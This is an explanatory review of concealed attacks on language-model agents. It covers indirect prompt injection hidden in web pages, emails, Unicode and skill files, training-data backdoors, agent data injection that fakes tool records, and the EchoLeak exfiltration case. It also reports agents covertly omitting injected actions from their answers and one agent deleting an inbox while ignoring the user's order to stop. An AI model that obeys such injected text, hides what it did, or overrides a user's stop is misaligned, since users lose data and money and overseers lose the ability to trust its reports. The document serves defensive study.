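# Hidden behaviour in language model agents: concealed prompt injection and backdoors

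## Agents, prompt injection and backdoors: the background

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a shell (a computer's command line), and reading what they return. People use agents to sort mail, fix software and make bookings, and leave most of the small decisions to them. When the agent finishes, it gives the user a short written answer, called its final response.

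An agent can act against its user while its answer looks normal. One cause is prompt injection, which is text written so that a model follows it as an instruction. Attackers often place this text in an email or web page that the agent will read during a task. Another cause is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in the model that appears only when a cue, called the trigger, is present. Attackers can also leave text in an agent's stored memory or tools, where it takes effect in later tasks.

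### The agent loop

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In one case from the study, a user asks an assistant with access to a work inbox to check for urgent emails, and one of the unread messages concerns a contract deadline.

When no attacker is involved, the model first writes some reasoning, concluding that it needs to see the unread messages. It then issues a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result, here the text of the messages, to the model's input. The model reasons again with the messages included, and may open one of them or mark a newsletter as read. This cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes its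 final response, a summary with the contract deadline near the top.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop, in which an agent answered questions using a very simple Wikipedia tool. The agent could search for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. It also wrote "thoughts", which changed nothing in the outside world and only added text for later steps to build on. Yao and colleagues considered it an advantage that a person could read the whole record and tell which facts came from Wikipedia and which from the model. Reading the whole record was realistic because runs rarely needed as many as seven steps.

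In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) define an agent's state after step *t* as Sₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁…Aₜ, O₁…Oₜ), where Tᵤ is the user task, each action A consists of reasoning R and tool calls C, and each observation O is what the tools returned. The model computes its next action from the whole state, Aₜ₊₁ = π(Sₜ), and the environment runs the calls, Oₜ₊₁ = Exec(Cₜ₊₁). Anything a tool returns can therefore affect every later action, but the user receives only the final response, which is the text of the last step.

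| Step | In the email example | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| User task | A request to check for urgent emails | Yes, the user wrote it |
| Reasoning | The agent plans to list the unread messages | Seldom in full |
| Tool call | A request to the email account | Often available in a history, seldom read |
| Tool result | The text of the messages | Often available in a history, seldom read |
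| Repetition | The agent opens messages and marks some as read | Often available in a history, seldom read |
| Final response | A summary of what is urgent | Yes |

An agent's trace is the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. In the model that Lee and colleagues use, the user sees only the final response. According to Dziemian and colleagues, most agent interfaces in real products do offer a history of tool calls, but these histories are too long and complicated for people to check effectively, and the leading providers typically withhold the raw reasoning. Users could therefore often find evidence of what an agent did, but most rely on the final response.

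### Instructions and data in one stream

Tool results have to influence what an agent does. An email assistant, for example, cannot summarise an inbox without using its contents. Sometimes the user also wants the agent to follow instructions it finds there, such as those in their manager's last email. The difficulty is letting the agent use the contents of emails without letting anyone who sends one control it.

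Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain that a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and tool results as one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Special markers called role tags divide the sequence and label each part with its source. The labels also imply a ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and tool results may supply information but not instructions. Language models have no firm mechanism for enforcing this ranking. The tags are just more input, and whether a model follows the ranking depends on what it learned in training.

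*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) compares prompt injection with an older weakness involving SQL, a language programs use to query databases. On a carelessly built website, an attacker can type SQL commands into a form field and the database will run them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. A language model has no mechanism that could provide such a guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

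*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar problem in telephone networks, where people could affect the network by whistling into a handset until AT&T's redesign put control commands and voices on separate channels. This separation became standard in the 1980s. Schneier on Security groups prompt injection with SQL injection. David C agrees that the two look alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. Developers can mark which text is data or train the model to favour the user's instructions. According to David C, these measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't strictly separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does.

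In earlier experiments, moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The model might have misidentified where the text came from, or it might have identified the source correctly and ignored the ranking of roles. To tell these explanations apart, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of models. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags, so that a probe could learn only from the tag. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that the style of the text affected the probe's results more than the tags did. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation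 as user text, it was 85% again, with only 2% for "user".

This example is one conversation with one small model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and a related result for agents. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most.

Their paper also explains why a refusal can mislead a tester. A model may refuse an injected command because its internal processing has registered the text as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. The two refusals look the same in a test, but in the second case the model may obey as soon as somebody words the attack differently.

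### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, so the user is not being deceived. The user may want, for example, to make a chatbot break its content rules or reveal its developer's instructions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into content that somebody else's agent is likely to read. The agent encounters them during ordinary work, so the attacker never touches the user's session. What the attacker wants the agent to do is called the injected task, to distinguish it from the user task. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the same attack agent hijacking.

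The content can reach the model in several ways. A search may turn up a web page the attacker has prepared, or the attacker may send an email. Greshake and colleagues also include text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat without noticing the instruction hidden in it. This last case is close to direct injection because the instruction arrives in the user's own message, but someone else wrote it and the user is still the victim.

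Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. In one test, they put instructions in the comments of a web page's source code, which a browser does not display, and Bing Chat acted on them when it was open in a sidebar next to the page. Bing Chat ended the conversation when users typed some kinds of attack text, but it followed the same kinds of text when they were on the page, so the existing safeguard did not cover page content. These demonstrations used local pages and simulated tools. They showed that the attack was possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded.

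### Backdoors

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network or downloads a ready-made one. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they added altered copies of photographs to a training set of traffic signs. In these copies, a stop sign carried a small sticker and was labelled "speed limit". Adding attacker-chosen material to training data in this way is called poisoning.

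The backdoored network classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on which of three stickers Gu and colleagues had used. Its average accuracy on clean inputs (pictures without the trigger) was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without the backdoor. A yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near the researchers' office also triggered the error.

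The customer usually checks the network by testing it on pictures held back from training. None of those pictures has the sticker, so the test covers only the normal behaviour, and the network passes. With one of the stickers, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%. A customer might have noticed this by comparing the results for each class with those of a network without the backdoor, but customers who outsource their training are unlikely to have one.

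In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a topic, a date or a whole situation. Some writers call a backdoor a "trojan". A model learns a backdoor in training, whereas it reads an injection during the task. Greshake and colleagues compared backdoors to indirect injection and noted that injection takes less skill and money and requires almost no control over the model. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data or the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Copies of the weights then contain the backdoor, which can still have an effect after retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 75% on clean pictures and 62% on pictures with the trigger.

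### One missed deadline, two possible causes

In the contest scenario, the inbox also contains what looks like a marketing email. Its body tells the agent to mark the contract-deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. When the agent lists the unread messages, the tool result includes the marketing email, and the agent treats the instruction as if the user had given it. It marks the deadline email as read, using the same function it would use on a newsletter, and then gives the user a summary of the other messages.

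Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that fit the kind of work the agent is already doing, so the call to mark an email as read does not look out of place. Contestants had an easier task than real attackers would, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess.

Now suppose there is no marketing email, but the assistant has a backdoor. Somebody poisoned its training data with examples in which a certain supplier's name appears in the inbox and the assistant marks that supplier's deadline notices as read without mentioning them. In all the other examples it behaves well. Months later the supplier sends an honest reminder, and the assistant marks it as read and leaves it out of the summary. This hypothetical backdoor would require the model to learn more than the one wrong label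 in *BadNets*, because the assistant would have to learn to make a tool call and omit the notice together. The user would get the same summary as with the marketing email and miss the same deadline.

### The instruction, the action and its cause

When people call such an attack "hidden", they may mean that the instruction, the action, or the cause of the action is hidden. An attacker can conceal any of these and leave the others visible.

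The instruction in the marketing email might be visible to anyone who opens the message, or it might be in a part of the email that the mail program does not display. In the backdoor version, the task never includes such an instruction, and the supplier's name triggers the behaviour instead.

The action is the change to the deadline email and its omission from the summary. Lee and colleagues call a successful injection covert when the final response leaves out the injected task and overt when the response reveals the task. An action missing from the final response may still be visible in the tool history. In both versions of the example, the history contains the call that marked the email as read.

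Users can also know what an agent did but be wrong about why. Greshake and colleagues injected Bing Chat with an instruction not to give answers from *The New York Times*. When asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that the paper had lost its credibility, and in one session it cited an article about the paper's Twitter verification badge as support. The user could see that the chatbot was avoiding the newspaper but was given a false reason. Similarly, in one coding scenario in the contest, the agent had to run a destructive command and present it to the user as routine maintenance that the project recommended.

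A full trace would help an investigator more in the injected version of the email case than in the backdoored one. The injected run's trace includes the text of the marketing email, so a patient investigator could find the sentence that caused the behaviour. The backdoored run's trace shows the same call to mark the email as read, but every message in the inbox is genuine.

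## Why an attacker gains when the user does not notice

If the user in the email example finds the missing contract notice an hour later, they can still reply before the deadline and stop relying on the agent's summaries. Against other attacks, a user who notices in time can stop the task, ask a bank to reverse a payment, or revoke the agent's passwords and access keys so that stolen copies no longer work. They can also warn colleagues who use the same assistant and report the attack to its developer, who may be able to block it for everyone.

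A user who notices an attack may be able to reverse a payment, which takes back what the attacker gained from that victim. Reporting the attack can do more lasting damage, because the attacker may lose the method. If nobody notices, the attacker keeps the gain and can use the method again, perhaps on the same person. Lee and colleagues point out that a user who has seen nothing wrong may go on trusting the compromised system.

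In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) calls going undetected "the condition that enables real damage at scale". He wrote this for Gray Swan, which sells monitoring for agents. Gray Swan also ran the contest described earlier and made concealment a condition of winning. The claim depends heavily on the words "at scale", because a single attack can do serious damage even when the user sees it.

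### How long an attack has to stay hidden

An attack that deletes data does not need to stay hidden. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of test attacks on agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, includes attacks that aim to delete the user's local files, emails or chat messages. If the attacker only wants to destroy data and the user has no backup, the harm is complete as soon as the tool call runs.

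*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an accident in which noticing the problem did little to help. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to. No attacker was involved, but a user who sees an injected deletion happening could be just as helpless.

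If an attacker uses a stolen access key at once, concealment would only help them come back later with the same key. The key works for anyone who holds it until the owner revokes it, and software can use it to copy a database long before a person has read the agent's answer.

A fraudulent payment only has to stay hidden for a limited time. While the transfer is pending, the user may be able to cancel it. Once it has settled and the recipient has moved the money on, the user may not be able to recover anything, even after discovering the fraud. Until then, leaving the payment out of the agent's final response may not be enough to hide it, because the bank might alert the user.

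Other attacks benefit the attacker only while they stay hidden. Dziemian and colleagues describe a type of coding scenario in which a user asks an agent to fix a bug and the injected task is to add a concealed way into the program. A developer who finds the altered code will remove it, so the attacker keeps access only while it goes unnoticed. An attack that makes an agent keep sending out copies of new documents must also go unnoticed to continue.

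An attacker who steers a recommendation, as when Bing Chat avoided *The New York Times*, only has to hide the cause. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product. The seller uses this text to instruct a personal assistant to favour the product, relate it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller never sees the user's private information and doesn't change any facts about the products. The assistant tailors the recommendation itself, using information it is allowed to have.

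Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models as simulated users, in three test environments. The simulated users chose the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model, with average increases of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Real people might be harder to persuade. But the product always met the user's core requirements, even when it was worse or more expensive than its rivals, so a real buyer might never have reason to be suspicious.

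### A worked example with invented numbers

Even an attacker who openly deletes files benefits from concealment if they want to reuse the method on other people. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much they benefit.

Suppose an attacker uses one method on many users. Somebody notices each harmful act with probability *d*, independently of the others, and the first person to notice reports the method, which ends the campaign. Let *E* be the average number of acts, including the one that somebody notices. The attacker always carries out at least one act. With probability 1 − *d* nobody notices it, and the attacker then carries out another *E* acts on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *d*)*E*, and *E* = 1/*d*.

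| Chance that somebody notices each act (*d*) | Average number of acts up to discovery (1/*d*) | Chance that 20 acts in a row go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67% |

Now suppose each act is a theft of £100, and a user who notices a theft gets that £100 back. The attacker loses the money from the last theft but keeps the rest, which averages £100 when *d* is 0.5 and £4,900 when *d* is 0.02. Reducing *d* by a factor of 25 therefore increases the attacker's average takings by a factor of 49.

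The least realistic assumption is that the campaign ends once a victim notices the harm. A victim might see that a file is missing without realising that the agent deleted it, or might realise this and not tell anyone. If half of victims notice the loss, 40% of those who notice trace it to the agent, and 10% of those who trace it report it, the developer hears about only one act in 50 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02). An attack with no concealment could then last as long as a well-hidden one. However, a developer who receives one report may be able to search its records for the same injected text and find earlier victims, which would reduce the attacker's gain.

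Concealment can also make some attacks fail that would otherwise have worked, because the agent has to carry out the injected task and then leave it out of the answer. An attacker who wants a one-off deletion may have no reason to accept that risk.

### Adversaries who do not want to be caught

Cryptographers have studied attackers who want to avoid being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) considers parties who do not trust one another but want to compute something together from their private data. Designers of such protocols had usually assumed that a dishonest party either follows the rules while trying to learn more than it should, or will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary, which will break any rule, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat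 with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor.

A protocol with ε = 0.5 may miss half of all cheating attempts and still be good enough for dealing with a company that has a reputation to lose. If a cheater gains *g* by succeeding and loses *L* when caught, it gains on average when (1 − ε)*g* is greater than ε*L*. At ε = 0.5, any penalty larger than the gain makes cheating a loss on average, but at ε = 0.02 the penalty has to be more than 49 times the gain.

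Lee and colleagues cite this work as a source for their idea of covert success. The comparison is useful but loose, because the parties to a protocol know who they are dealing with, while someone who plants text in an email or on a web page may be anonymous. If a user catches the attack, the attacker probably loses only the method and whatever it would have earned. A detection rate that keeps a business partner honest may therefore not deter the attacker.

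### Whether users would find the action in the trace

One objection is that *d* need not be small, because users can check the tool history and many products ask for approval before risky actions. An approval request comes before the action, so it can prevent even a deletion, but the history helps only if somebody reads it while some of the harm can still be prevented or undone.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. These programmers should be among the people best able to judge these requests, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

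Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 70% among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who were not. The second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but they do not claim that awareness causes carelessness.

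Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

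Approval prompts are often hard to judge even for users who read them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Its analysis of 290 reports found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. Some involved both.

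Clearer prompts may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most of the decisions themselves during the day. In this group, 148 of the unrequested actions (about 60%) went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

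Another group in Yan's study had to approve every action individually. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the unrequested actions, which implies that roughly two in five still went through. Yan had scripted the actions, so these were not prompt injections, and participants had no real money or files at stake. Some may have liked what the agent proposed. Even so, participants had a description of each action in front of them when they approved it, so they did not lack information about what the agent would do.

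The evidence on whether users read the history afterwards is more mixed. Two thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, which is the best evidence for the objection. But in the same survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Wu and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether respondents logged or audited an agent's actions, and only 20% said they did. A developer who glances at the steps while the agent works could truthfully answer yes to Salerno and colleagues' question and no to Wu and colleagues'.

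In both surveys, volunteers described their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Neither survey measured how often a person finds an injected action in a real trace, so we can't use these percentages as a value for *d*. But they make it seem unlikely that an unsuspecting user would reliably find one unwanted call among many normal ones. A trace may be more useful to monitoring software, which isn't affected by fatigue.

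### EchoLeak and the confinement problem

Computer scientists were already worried in 1973 about programs that do their job properly while leaking data. That year, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else and wants to stop it from passing the data on. Lampson pointed out that even if the customer blocks the obvious routes, such as writing to a shared file, the program could hide information in the bill it sends to its owner, or vary its use of the machine in a pattern that another program can detect. The customer therefore can't tell from a correct result whether the data stayed private.

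Indirect prompt injection raises the same problem for agents, even when the developer is honest. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found such a case, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of it.

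The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that read as if they were meant for the recipient. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant, follows the instructions, and includes sensitive data in its output in a form that makes the employee's browser send it to the attacker. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything, so the attack is called "zero-click". Aim's researchers could also make Copilot omit the email from the sources it mentioned, so the employee would have had no obvious clue to investigate. As far as they know, neither users nor administrators could have prevented the attack.

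*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot and discovered the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had finished the repair. In the worked example, the first report ended the campaign immediately. Microsoft needed about five months to repair Copilot, and an attacker who had found the flaw independently might have been able to use it for some of that time.

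Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral describe it in *EchoLeak* as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Willison (2025) considers it an extended version of data-theft attacks already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system can access private data, is exposed to text from an attacker and can send data out.

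Nobody has publicly identified a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that none of its customers were affected, and Ravia writes that Aim's researchers did not know of any who were. Neither Goldman nor Ravia explains how Microsoft checked. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody was attacked, because victims would have received an ordinary answer to their question. Microsoft's records of what Copilot retrieved and sent would be much better evidence.

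## Hiding the instruction from people who read the same content

In EchoLeak, the employee never had to open the attacker's email. Attackers can also hide an instruction from people who do open an email or web page, because a person and a model often receive different versions of the same content.

### What a page shows and what a model receives

A web page arrives as source code, which contains the text and directions for displaying it. The browser follows these directions to show a person the page. An agent's browsing tool may instead give the model the source code, plain text taken from it, or a simplified list of what is on the page. An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, but the other formats can include text that never appeared on the screen.

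*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, a group of researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages that hide text with ordinary styling, by making it transparent, shrinking it to nothing, placing it beyond the edge of the screen, or matching its colour to the background. One scam advert contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in various ways and aimed at AI systems that review adverts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled one of these systems in real use.

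Source code also has places for text that browsers do not display, such as programmers' comments and metadata for search engines. The server sends more information in headers, which arrive before the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. About 70% were in parts of the response that browsers do not display, and roughly half of the total were in headers. An agent receives a header only if its browsing tool passes it on, so many of these instructions may never reach a model.

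The most common styling method was text too close in colour to its background, with 2,397 cases. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, a threshold used in accessibility guidelines, so people could probably read some of it with effort.

An attacker can also write the instruction in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes some that display as nothing. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses a demonstration with a "skill", a file of directions that Anthropic's Claude loads for a particular kind of work. The attacker took a legitimate skill about security practices and used invisible characters to add an instruction to run a command. Anyone reviewing the file would see only the original advice, but Claude could read the addition.

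A server can also try to recognise automated visitors and send them a different page, which is known as cloaking. A person who inspects the source code in their own browser will not find the instruction, because the server never sent it to them. Khodayari and colleagues mention cloaking mainly as a way for publishers to interfere with unwanted agents, and say that few sites use it yet. Unit 42 found a simpler, related method, in which a script assembles the hidden text after the page has loaded, so a scanner that reads only the original source code would miss it.

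A model may ignore an instruction even when it is hidden from people. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing instructions from their collection. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Plain text loses the cues that separate a comment or a hidden block from the article around it. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, 2026) reports a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text succeeded every time against an email summariser with no safeguards. The test used one system and an attack prepared for it, whereas many of the instructions on the web are crude.

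### Instructions in plain sight

An instruction can also be fully visible and attract no attention. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent should send the report if the user told it to follow the document, but not if the user asked for a summary, so you cannot tell from the wording alone whether the instruction is legitimate.

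Attackers can write instructions that look normal where they appear. In one demonstration that Chang and colleagues discuss, the instruction was in a public bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked like an ordinary problem to investigate, so a user asked an agent to deal with it. While working on the bug, the agent retrieved information from the user's private projects and published it.

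*MobileProbe* (2026) tests similar attacks on agents that operate phone apps. In one case, the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email, and the email says that the sender's phone number has changed and asks for a text message as well. The agent answers the email correctly and also texts the meeting time to the attacker's number. In another case, a promotional line in a product description leads the agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user wanted one. Changed phone numbers and special offers are common, so people would have little reason to suspect either message.

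A false policy notice can work the same way. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani found a page with a false notice that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. The site had also hidden this notice with styling, but a visible copy would have looked like many genuine ones. Unit 42 found an imitation betting site with visible footer text that described the site as the only official and trustworthy source.

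### Agent data injection

An attacker may not need to change the agent's task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that falsify data the agent trusts, such as who sent an email or which button is which. The agent continues with the user's task but acts on false information.

Tool results mix trusted and untrusted data. Choi and colleagues class the sender's address in an email as trusted, because the email tool supplies it, and the body as untrusted, because anyone can write it. In agent data injection, the attacker writes untrusted text that imitates the format of the tool's records. If that text is in the body of an email, conventional software would still treat all of it as one email, but a language model may read part of it as a second email from somebody the user knows.

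Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in two formulas. Let *I* be the instructions from the developer and user, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which the attacker can add only to *U*. In slightly simplified notation:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

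The ≈ means the model's output is almost the same on both sides. In the first attack, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were an instruction. In the second, it behaves as if the tool had verified the text. A defence that only separates instructions from data does not protect against the second attack.

The researchers tried three versions on real products. In the first, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise product reviews. The agent's tool gives every button an identifier, and one review contains text that looks like an entry for a "Read More" button but has the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. The agent tries to open more reviews but buys the product instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers that an attacker could not easily predict.

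Page-reading tools of this kind remove invisible content before the model sees the page. The fake button got through because it was part of a visible review.

The other two versions worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which are all coding agents. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger's comment contains what looks to the model like a separate comment in which the maintainer recommends a command, and the agent runs the command because the user asked for the maintainer's fix. In the other, the description of a proposed code change is made to look like the record of a check the agent has just made. The agent concludes that it has seen harmless code and accepts the change without reading the real code.

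Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems when the researchers reported them.

### Why approval prompts helped little

Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm before it clicked, but it didn't say which element it wanted to click or why, so the user couldn't tell a normal click from one that made a purchase.

The coding agents also asked before running a command, and they displayed their reasoning. But the model had already accepted the false data, so it presented the command as the maintainer's fix. Even a user who read every word would have received a plausible but wrong explanation, so approval fatigue was not the main problem. Choi and colleagues did not test this with users. They expect that a developer who examined the code change outside the agent could notice the attack, but the developer would then be doing by hand the review they had delegated to the agent.

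### How often false data fooled the models

Choi and colleagues first tested six models by asking simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote a comment. The models returned the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of attacks on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33% to 100% of attacks on lists of web page elements.

They then ran a complete agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking. Without any added defence, 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. Some of this gap may be because data injection was new, while the instruction injections came from an existing public benchmark, so developers had had time to train models against similar attacks. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

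Software that looks for injected instructions missed most of the attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that checks incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the real cause in only one of those. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so there was little mismatch to detect.

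Other defences helped more, at different costs.

| Defence added to the agent | Data injection attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on the tool's data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting which actions the agent may take (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from (CaMeL Strict) | 0% | 36.5% |

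Random labels made it hard to imitate a particular field, but did not stop an attacker from adding a false item to a list. For example, an agent that totalled transactions still included the false one. Strict tracking stopped every attack but prevented the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work.

### What researchers have found on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete files. These malicious attempts were mostly unsophisticated,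 and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not report the number of cases, so the increase could be only a few pages. The archive also leaves out most social media.

Forcepoint's report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, came out the same month. In it, Sewani describes ten instructions found on live websites. Four were in comments, four were hidden with styling or accessibility features, one was in metadata and one was visible. Sewani concludes that attackers are using injection as a weapon. He classes the page with the copyright notice as a denial-of-service attack, but it also contained an instruction to write a poem about corn, and Google would probably have called it a prank. Sewani gives no evidence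 that any of the ten instructions worked on a real user's agent.

The counts from Khodayari and colleagues are closer to Google's account. More than half of the instructions they confirmed were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Over 4,000 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Of those found in Common Crawl, 81% came from the site's own operator and fewer than 2% from users' comments and posts.

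Sewani suspects organised activity because several sites shared the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, but people copying a joke or a protective notice would also produce this pattern. Zscaler, another security company, gives better evidence in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), which traces ten fraudulent sites to code projects under a single GitHub account. One of the sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's report in March.

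Another of the ten sites imitates the documentation for a programming library. It says that developers need a $3 licence key to fix an error, and repeats this in metadata and off-screen text. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models without using real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gives only one outcome per model, so the test doesn't show how often each model makes this mistake.

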